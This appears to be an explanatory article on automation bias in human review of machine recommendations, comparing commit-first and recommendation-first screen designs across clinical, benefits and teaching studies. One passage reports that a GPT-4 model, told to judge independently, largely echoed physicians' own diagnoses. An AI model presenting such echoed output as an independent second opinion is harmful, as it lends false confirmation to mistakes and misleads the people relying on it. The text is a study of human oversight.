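# Designing review screens against automation bias: friction, showing the case before the score, and equal accept and override controls

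## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in many settings where software proposes a decision and a person has to approve it. The reviewer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes but often doesn't. For example, a radiologist may grade a scan that a program has already graded, an official may rule on a benefit claim that arrives with a risk score, or an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may ask a programmer for permission to delete a folder.

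Review screens look much alike. One panel shows the case file, such as a scan, a claimant's documents or the command an agent is about to run. Another shows the recommendation, the machine's proposed decision, which may be a score, a flag, a label or a paragraph of text. Two buttons let the reviewer accept the recommendation or override it, which means rejecting or changing it. Designers have tried to reduce automation bias in three ways. They can add friction to accepting, for instance by making the reviewer open the evidence first. They can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has seen the case. Or they can design the buttons so that overriding takes no more effort than accepting. People accept wrong recommendations for more than one reason, and how much each change helps depends on the reason.

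### Commission, omission and anchoring

In a classic 1992 flight simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist (recounted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026). Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. An official reviewing benefits claims on a screen commits an error of commission by confirming a refusal that the claimant's payslips contradict, and an error of omission by approving a doubtful claim because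 no flag appeared.

Omission errors get less attention, perhaps because nothing on the screen marks what was missed, but they can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at those cancers less often and for a shorter time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set deliberately included many AI misses.

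Anchoring is a related effect: the pull that a value or answer seen early exerts on a later judgment. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice. Write *I* for a person's own initial estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final answer:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees a machine estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the advice changed nothing and 1 means they adopted it fully. A weight near 0.5 is roughly what a rational person would give to advice that is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. The harm occurs when reviewers give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

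In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour-cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a machine's estimate in view. Accuracy improved overall, but the machine's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

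Bias and anchoring are tendencies, so an office has to count errors to know how its reviewers are doing. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that human-factors researchers have long called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", and often blame disuse on false alarms. Newer work on "algorithm aversion" shows that people who see a program err can discount it even where it outperforms them. Any design that makes reviewers warier of the machine risks raising underreliance.

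### Not looking, and looking without effect

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the reviewer has paid attention to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both forms require evidence that a competent reviewer could have recognised as contradicting the machine. An official who accepts a wrong score because the file contains nothing against it, or because the caseload leaves no time to read the file, makes a mistake but does not show bias in this sense. Preventing such mistakes requires changes to the file or to staffing. A screen step that makes reviewers look at the evidence can correct only the weak form of bias.

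Reviewers who accept a wrong recommendation without checking it may be saving effort by using the machine's answer in place of their own search. Others see the contrary evidence but still accept the recommendation, possibly because they trust the machine more than its record warrants.

An electronic prescribing experiment by David Lyell and colleagues (2017) illustrates the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support. Errors rose partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

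For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues point to the pathology experiment. In 67 of the 560 machine-assisted estimates, the experts adopted the machine's figure against their own earlier assessment. They became more accurate in 29 of those cases and less accurate in 38. But these cases seem to fit strong bias less closely than the paper suggests. Researchers leave two weeks between rounds so that participants will not carry over their first answers, and an expert who has forgotten an estimate is hardly overruling it. Some of the 38 reversals may also reflect ordinary inconsistency in judging the same image twice, which the experiment can't rule out because nobody repeated the task unaided.

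The same paper cites cleaner evidence from a trust game, in which Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) let players study a partner's record before deciding whether to cooperate. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

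A person who is unsure, and who knows that the machine is usually right, may do best to follow it, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that reliance is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who doubts an AI's high-risk label for an applicant with irregular gig-work income, knows that the training data underrepresent such people, and defers anyway. The answer works for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt this output. It is less convincing for a reviewer with only a vague doubt, who may be following a good policy that sometimes fails.

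Reviewers can also look at the evidence without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of them, an automated aid proposed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned these students to check the aid's diagnoses, which were all correct until a wrong one late in the session. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

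The program logged every reading that the students opened. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the necessary readings and 11 had opened all of them. The 18 had also spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues infer that some people discount what they find and that others look without taking it in. A screen that required the evidence to be open would have stopped none of the 11. These counts come from only 18 students, though. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, by contrast, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly.

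Some reviewers without automation bias still accept wrong recommendations because overriding them is risky for the reviewer. Doctors in the United States who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from opioids, can be flagged as overprescribers, which puts their reputation and possibly their licence at stake. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of a decision. Showing reviewers more evidence, or presenting it in a better order, does not address that motive, but changing the consequences of an override for the reviewer might.

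### How much wrong advice costs

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

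| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped reviewers but did not stop them from accepting wrong recommendations. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also concluded that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

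The drop of 60 points among inexperienced readers overstates the harm, however. The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so part of the gap may reflect how much right suggestions helped rather than how much wrong ones hurt. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that nothing was at stake for any patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, which did measure accuracy without AI and found that wrong AI advice lowered it significantly. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert, which is in some tension with the result of the trust game.

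Reviewers may also accept wrong recommendations from language models, which present their advice as fluent argument. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could use conventional resources and consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

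Blinded graders scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only three of the six cases contained a planted error, so the effect in those cases was probably larger. If the averages cover all six cases and the whole gap arose in those three, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy there by nearly 37 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the drop.

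A later trial suggests that reviewers accept wrong answers partly because they don't know which ones to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1 under a similar design, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

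Some studies report lower rates, but these measure something different. Rosbach and colleagues found a 7% rate of automation bias in their experiment, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. They counted 38 harmful reversals out of all 560 assisted estimates, but in most of those estimates the experts had no opportunity to make such an error. An overreliance rate includes only cases where the recommendation was wrong, so it can be many times higher for the same reviewers.

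### A thousand benefit claims

An invented example illustrates these rates and will also serve to compare designs later. An office decides 1,000 benefit claims, each with a yes or a no. A machine recommends an answer for every claim and is right in 900, so the office would make 100 errors if it followed every recommendation.

Suppose the office adds a reviewer who accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones. The reviewer accepts 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. Because a claim has only two possible answers, each of those 45 rejections turns a right decision into a wrong one. The total is 105 errors, five more than the machine would have made alone.

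In general, for this office:

errors = 100 × overreliance rate + 900 × underreliance rate

Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so each percentage point of underreliance adds as many errors as nine points of overreliance. With overreliance at 60%, the reviewer makes fewer errors than the machine alone only if underreliance stays below about 4.4%. If a new screen cuts overreliance to 40% and changes nothing else, errors per 1,000 cases fall from 60 + 45 = 105 to 40 + 45 = 85. But if the same screen also makes the reviewer suspicious enough to reject 8% of the right recommendations, errors rise to 40 + 72 = 112, which is more than with the old screen.

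The sum counts all errors equally, but a real office would not, because refusing a family money it is owed is a different mistake from paying a claim that should have been rejected. The total also changes as the software improves. If the software is right in 950 of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer still accepts 60% of its wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of its right ones, the expected total is 30 + 47.5, or about 78 errors, compared with 50 for the software alone.

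## Showing the case before the score

Showing the case before the score changes only the order in which the reviewer sees them. If a number seen early pulls later judgments towards it, a reviewer who reads the case first should judge it more independently. That should reduce overreliance on the score, but it may also increase underreliance, because people who have already made up their minds can be slow to take good advice.

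### From the file to the final decision

In the benefits office example, an official opens a claim and sees the form, the payslips and the tenancy agreement, while the recommendation panel stays blank. The official works out whether the claimant qualifies. Then the recommendation appears, such as "refuse" with a score of 82. The official compares it with the file, keeps or revises the first judgment, and submits the decision.

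In a case-first order, the official may only have to click a button to see the recommendation. In a commit-first order, which is stricter, the button works only after the official has recorded a provisional decision to pay or refuse. In a recommendation-first order, the official sees the recommendation, such as "refuse", as soon as the claim opens.

When a screen simply shows the case before the recommendation, an official in a hurry can click through to the recommendation without reading the case. Requiring the official to record a decision first makes this harder, though they can still enter a careless guess. The recorded decision also gives them something definite to compare with the machine's recommendation, so a disagreement is hard to overlook. But people may defend an answer once they have written it down.

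All the experiments below that changed the order for people making judgments had them record a judgment before the machine's output appeared, so they tested commit-first order. None had a group that saw the case before the output without recording anything, so they can't separate the benefit of an undisturbed first look from the effects of writing an answer down. A screen that simply shows the case first remains largely untested.

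Some recommendations are also hard to hide. If an office sorts its queue by risk score, the official can guess the score from a claim's place in the list. When an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder, the screen has to show the proposed command because that is what the programmer is judging. The screen could still hold back the agent's explanation, or a "low risk" label from another program, until the programmer has looked at the command and the folder.

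The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice they receive. Someone who first says 40, receives advice of 70 and settles on 55 has moved half the distance, which is a weight of (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. Calculating the weight requires the first answer, which a recommendation-first screen never collects. When an official using such a screen agrees with the machine, nobody can tell whether the official gave way or would have reached the same decision alone. A commit-first screen makes it possible to tell because it records the official's first answer as part of the review.

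In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.51. For comparison, they cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI, where the figure was about 0.54. Their own figure comes from a variant of the formula that ignores direction:

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

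If a pathologist starts at 40, sees advice of 70 and ends at 30, the usual formula gives −0.33 and the variant gives 0.2. The variant therefore counts random drift away from the advice as a response to it, and the pathologists' estimates had two weeks to drift. A regression on the same data, which accounts for direction, gave the machine's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. The experiment doesn't show how order affects the machine's influence, because no one in it committed to an answer just before seeing the advice and kept that answer on the screen.

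### A weaker pull

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known direct comparison of the two orders. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 dog X-rays and decided which, if any, of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence level for every finding and marked those at 60% or higher with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise them.

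Radiologists who saw the tool's recommendation first reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who committed to their own judgment first. The evidence for this difference is not very strong. A one-sided test gave p = 0.07, which was significant only because the researchers had set their threshold at 0.1.

Findings near the 60% confidence threshold give clearer evidence, because a finding at 61% should look much like one at 59%, except that it has a triangle beside it. At the threshold, the share of findings that radiologists reported jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points in the recommendation-first group and 11 points in the commit-first group (p < 0.01 for the difference). Most of the 11-point jump probably reflects the images themselves rather than the triangle, because the commit-first radiologists added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the tool's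 output, about 4% of all the findings flagged to them.

The tool's influence also depended on how urgent the finding was. Among flagged findings that did not need immediate care, the recommendation-first group reported 76% and the commit-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is tentative, but one possible explanation is that people rely on a tool most when they are least inclined to work hard. If so, a commit-first order might help an office little on the cases that reviewers already take most seriously.

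Most of the tool's output in that experiment was right. Testing how order affects people's responses to bad advice requires a good deal of bad advice, which Yan (2026) supplied in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomized 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups of 80. One group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one worked without AI. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

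For the two groups with AI, six of the 12 recommendations were right and six contained a deliberate error in polished professional language. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished the work and took part in other ways. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the inference that this pupil was disengaged.

When the recommendations were misleading, the commit-first group answered 53.5% of items correctly, compared with 37.3% for the recommendation-first group (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The recommendation-first group copied the misleading plan and reason in full 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the commit-first group. These figures exclude trainees who failed an attention check or rushed, but the result barely changed when Yan included them.

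Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than trainees with no AI. Those who recorded their own judgment before seeing the recommendation did about as well as the group without AI, so committing first seems to have prevented most of the harm. Yan's procedure doesn't show why. These trainees might have read the scenario more carefully, noticed conflicts more easily or simply stuck to what they had written.

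A third experiment used a task with no right answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary, and varied whether the summary or the reviews came first. Participants rated each product on five-point scales after every new piece of information. The researchers had edited the summaries to be favourable or unfavourable, so they often contradicted the reviews.

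In Wang and colleagues' model, a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 of a point in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had much the same influence in either position, so people who saw the summary first still responded to the underlying evidence once they read it. But the study showed everyone the reviews, while on a real review screen, a reviewer who has seen the recommendation may never open the file.

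Experimental results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay participants. Green and Chen found that provisional predictions brought marginal gains in accuracy, Fogliato and colleagues detected no difference in their own earlier experiment, and Buçinca and colleagues found that their "update" condition lowered reliance on wrong advice. On balance, having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see a recommendation does seem to weaken its influence. The size of the effect varies a lot, and it looks largest where the advice is wrong and the reviewer is inexperienced.

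### The first answer as an anchor

Reviewers can also become anchored to a judgment they recorded before seeing the score. In the X-ray experiment, the eight radiologists who committed to an answer first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. They changed about 5% of the answers on which they and the tool disagreed.

Whether that was stubbornness or good sense depends on who was right in those disagreements, which the published figures let us estimate roughly. The tool was right on 94% of findings, as judged by a majority of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier. The commit-first radiologists were right on 90%, and their final answers matched the tool's on 89%. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. The percentages therefore imply that the tool was right in about two thirds of the disagreements.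 Because the radiologists kept nearly all their answers, they rejected correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues define self-anchoring as keeping a wrong initial answer after receiving correct advice. They measure it with an odds ratio that compares the odds of keeping the wrong answer with the odds of correcting it. A value of 1 means that the two are equally common. They applied the measure to four medical experiments, in all of which participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

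| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Self-anchoring ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 12 | 80% | 6.94 |
| Bowel endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 7 | 78% | 0.20 |

Across all four experiments, clinicians kept a wrong answer about twice as often as good advice corrected it (a ratio of 2.00). The corresponding ratio for abandoning a right answer in favour of wrong advice was 0.19. Keeping their first answer protected these clinicians from bad advice but also stopped them from benefiting from good advice.

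Results vary widely between tasks, and reasonable behaviour may explain part of the variation. The radiologists reading MRI scans were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, about as often as the AI, so they had little reason to defer to it. The clinicians reading heart tracings started at 56% with an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they changed their answers much more readily. The X-ray figure comes from seven people and 12 images, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the four experiments had a group that saw the AI's recommendation first, which is a larger limitation. Some of the clinicians who rejected good advice after committing to an answer might also have rejected it if they had seen it first.

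*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with doctors, makes that comparison in a setting where a lot of trust in the model was warranted. It gave 70 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate on diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the model the case and saw its opinion before offering their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and decided whether to revise. Blinded graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

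The physicians' answers before any AI help averaged 75%. With the model, they averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group. The adjusted difference of 3.0 points could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which decide what happens to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The model alone averaged 87%, so a doctor who rejected its advice would usually score lower. Having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the model's should do worst in these conditions.

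The physicians in the AI-second group still used the advice. Their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12, far more movement than the veterinary radiologists showed. The display may be one reason. After the physicians had answered, the model was supposed to set out where its opinion and theirs agreed and differed, with a critique of each, whereas the radiologists got a column of numbers and triangles. If so, self-anchoring depends partly on how the screen presents a disagreement, and designers could reduce it while keeping the commit-first order. No experiment has yet compared the two displays.

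### When a change of order reduces errors

An office considering a commit-first order has to set the bad advice it would block against the good advice it would lose. Write *a* for the share of recommendations that are right, *o* for the overreliance rate and *u* for the underreliance rate. When each decision has only two possible answers, the expected number of errors per case is

(1 − *a*) × *o* + *a* × *u*

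Suppose the new order lowers overreliance to *o*′ and raises underreliance to *u*′. Subtracting the new total from the old one shows that errors fall only if

(1 − *a*) × (*o* − *o*′) > *a* × (*u*′ − *u*)

In words, the fall in overreliance, multiplied by the share of recommendations that are wrong, has to exceed the rise in underreliance, multiplied by the share that are right. Dividing both sides gives a rule that is easier to remember:

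(fall in overreliance) / (rise in underreliance) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is right, which are 9 for the benefits office. In the earlier example, overreliance fell from 60% to 40% and underreliance rose from 5% to 8%, so the ratio is 20 / 3, or about 6.7. Errors rose from 105 to 112 because this ratio is below 9. The office would break even if underreliance rose only to about 7.2%. If the software were right in 950 of 1,000 claims, the new order would add errors once underreliance passed about 6.1%.

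The X-ray and teaching experiments both report accuracy separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, which allows a rough test of the condition. The X-ray figures cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, because the labels for those findings should be the most reliable.

| Experiment | Advice | Correct, commit-first | Correct, recommendation-first |
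|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Right | 94% | 96% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Wrong | 66% | 62% |
| Yan | Right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Yan | Wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |

In the X-ray experiment, committing first raised accuracy by 4 points when the tool was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the tool was right. At those rates, committing first reduces errors only if the tool is right less than two thirds of the time. If the tool was right on these findings as often as on all findings, 94%, committing first would add about 1.6 errors per 100 findings. The standard errors are between 1 and 4 points, so the true gain and loss could both be close to zero. Over all findings, the recommendation-first radiologists were right 91% of the time and the commit-first radiologists 90%, which is no real difference.

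The trainee teachers chose among several plans and reasons, so they could reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Full copying of misleading advice fell by 21 points, but accuracy rose by only 16.2. For choices like these, the condition works better with changes in accuracy than with reliance rates. With a gain of 16.2 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 1.0 when it is right, a commit-first order improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is right less than about 94% of the time.

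That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a very small loss that Yan measured imprecisely. After adjusting for the trainees' earlier performance, Yan estimated an odds ratio of 0.82 for accuracy under good advice, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.13. An odds ratio of 0.82 implies a loss of 4 to 5 points and lowers the threshold to about 78%. At the low end of the interval, the loss is about 12 points and the threshold about 57%, while at the high end there is no loss. Yan notes that the trial was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well under good advice, and a reader who takes "no significant difference" to mean "no loss" could easily choose the wrong order.

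These rates may also not hold in a working office, because half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were wrong. If software errs in only one case in twenty, reviewers may check it less and accept more of its errors, so a commit-first order would have more errors to prevent. Or they may learn that changing their first answer to match the software's nearly always helps, and reject good advice less often. An office would have to measure both rates with its own staff and software.

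### Counting harm

The condition so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong recommendation does harm *H* and rejecting a right one does harm *h*. The new order then reduces total harm if

(1 − *a*) × *H* × (*o* − *o*′) > *a* × *h* × (*u*′ − *u*)

In the example, showing the case first prevents 20 errors of overreliance and adds 27 of underreliance. It is worthwhile if the harm of an overreliance error (*H*) is more than 1.35 times the harm of an underreliance error (*h*). It therefore suits a screening program whose wrong recommendations mostly say that a patient is healthy, because accepting one of those means missing a disease, while rejecting a correct recommendation usually means an unnecessary further test.

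Benefit claims are more complicated because accepting a wrong refusal and rejecting a right approval do the same harm. Both deny money to someone who qualifies. The office therefore has to split the errors by their effect on the claimant. Suppose 80 of the machine's 100 wrong recommendations are refusals of people who qualify, 300 of its 900 right ones are approvals, and the reliance rates are the same for approvals and refusals.

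| Effect of the new order | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by lower overreliance | 16 | 4 |
| Added by higher underreliance | 9 | 18 |
| Net change | −7 | +14 |

Total errors rise by seven, but wrongful refusals fall, so an office that considers a wrongful refusal more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer the new order. This depends on the mix of claims. If 700 of the right recommendations were approvals, the new order would add 21 wrongful refusals and 6 wrongful payments, making it worse however the office weighed the two errors.

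### Time and acceptance

Asking for two decisions per case may slow reviewers down. Fogliato and colleagues expected a substantial delay but found none, with images taking an average of 191 seconds in the commit-first order and 189 in the recommendation-first order. But individual radiologists varied so much in speed, from about one minute per image to more than six, that an extra minute could easily have gone undetected. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI-second group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six physicians who had not followed the AI-second procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. Dropping people after randomization can distort a comparison, but for long diagnostic cases a delay of about that size still seems more plausible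 than no delay.

Veterinary radiologists in the commit-first group gave the tool a lower average rating for speeding them up than those in the recommendation-first group (2.5 versus 4.2 out of 7). They also found it useful for fewer images (17% versus 36%), though that difference was not significant. Reviewers who think a tool is a nuisance may stop paying attention to it, or enter a token first answer just to see the recommendation.

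The order may also have changed how the radiologists responded to disagreement. When they reported a critical finding that the tool had not flagged, the recommendation-first group said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 22% of cases, and the commit-first group in 9%. These percentages have large standard errors, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, though, a commit-first order weakens a useful safeguard, because people who have already settled on an answer may take a conflicting result from the tool less seriously.

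Showing the case first may also affect patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine four appointments with an eye doctor. When the doctor looked at the scan and the AI's output together, participants trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had only highlighted features on the scan. When the doctor assessed the scan first, the type of AI made no significant difference to trust. Many written comments expressed worry that a mistaken AI would bias the doctor. The visits were imagined and the results do not show whether the decisions were better, but a hospital that has to tell patients about its AI might value being able to reassure them that the doctor assesses the scan first.

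### Keeping the machine's opinion independent

Designers who have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the machine's recommendation assume that the recommendation is an independent second opinion. A conventional risk score usually is, because the program calculates it from the case data and has no access to the reviewer's answer. A language model in a chat window may have access to everything the reviewer has typed, so its recommendation may not be independent.

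Everett and colleagues had foreseen that the physician's answers could influence the model, so they told it to complete its own analysis before considering them, although the answers arrived in the same message. When the person running the sessions noticed that the model's opinions looked suspiciously like the physicians', the researchers compared 29 cases from each group. In the AI-second group, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, they made the same comparison in the AI-first group, where the model had not seen any answers, and found full overlap in 3% of cases. For next steps, full overlap was 52% in the AI-second group and 24% in the AI-first group.

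The sample is small and the researchers thought of the analysis only afterwards, but the gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss. This kind of agreement is harmful when a physician has made a mistake, because it looks like independent confirmation. It also makes the trial's main result harder to interpret. The AI-second group may have scored lower on final diagnosis and next steps partly because the physicians kept their first answers, and partly because the model gave them a less independent opinion. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it is weaker evidence against commit-first order than it seems.

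Telling the model to ignore the reviewer's answer was evidently not enough. A safer design sends the model only the case file, stores its recommendation, and reveals it after the reviewer has committed to an answer. If the screen also needs to compare the two opinions, a separate request can do that once neither can influence the other.

Language models now review the output of other software, and researchers have tried a commit-first order on them too. In *Trusting the Tool*, models judged whether C and C++ code contained security flaws, using notes from a code analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. In the commit-first version, the model gave a verdict on the code alone, then received the notes and reconsidered.

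The researchers tried this with one model, deepseek-chat, on 237 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Compared with the ordinary presentation, the commit-first order raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, both when all the notes were true and under false assurances. Accuracy under false assurances rose more, from 59% to 72%, when a separate request checked each note against the code and the model then saw which notes the code contradicted. Combining the two methods gave a gain of only 6 points.

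Separate checking also helped on 300 new pairs, raising the same model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by 6 points, which could be chance. The researchers never tested the commit-first order on new pairs, and its 5-point gain may be smaller there, since a rewording of the notes that gained 18 points in an early test gained only 7 on new code. When they asked deepseek-chat directly whether each false assurance was true, it refuted 76% of them. Its mistakes in ordinary audits therefore seem to have come mainly from not checking the notes, and a commit-first order does not require a human or machine reviewer to check anything after the recommendation appears.

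## Giving evidence without a recommendation

A commit-first screen only delays the recommendation. Another design leaves it out and has the machine collect evidence for and against each possible decision, which the reviewer weighs before deciding. The computer scientist Tim Miller named this design "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Researchers also call it hypothesis-driven support, because the reviewer starts with a hypothesis, such as "this claimant does not qualify", and uses the machine to test it. A reviewer who never sees a recommendation can't simply accept it. But misleading evidence can still lead to a wrong decision, and the reviewer also loses the recommendations that would have been right.

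### The case for withholding the verdict

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and sets out the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you which to choose. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, though the description was not neutral.

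Most decision software recommends one option. Developers hoped that explanations would help people spot bad recommendations, but in several experiments people barely engaged with them. Miller adds that an explanation usually covers only why the recommended option is right, so a reviewer who doubts it learns little about the alternatives. In Miller's view, having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation has the same limitation, because the software still presents a case for only one option.

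Miller also argues that evaluative AI suits the way experts think. They use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence about each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

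People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, a weakness in the argument that Miller acknowledges. Miller replies that reviewers will engage more when they control which options to explore, which is plausible but needs testing. Miller also limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave the reviewer time to think.

### What the official would see

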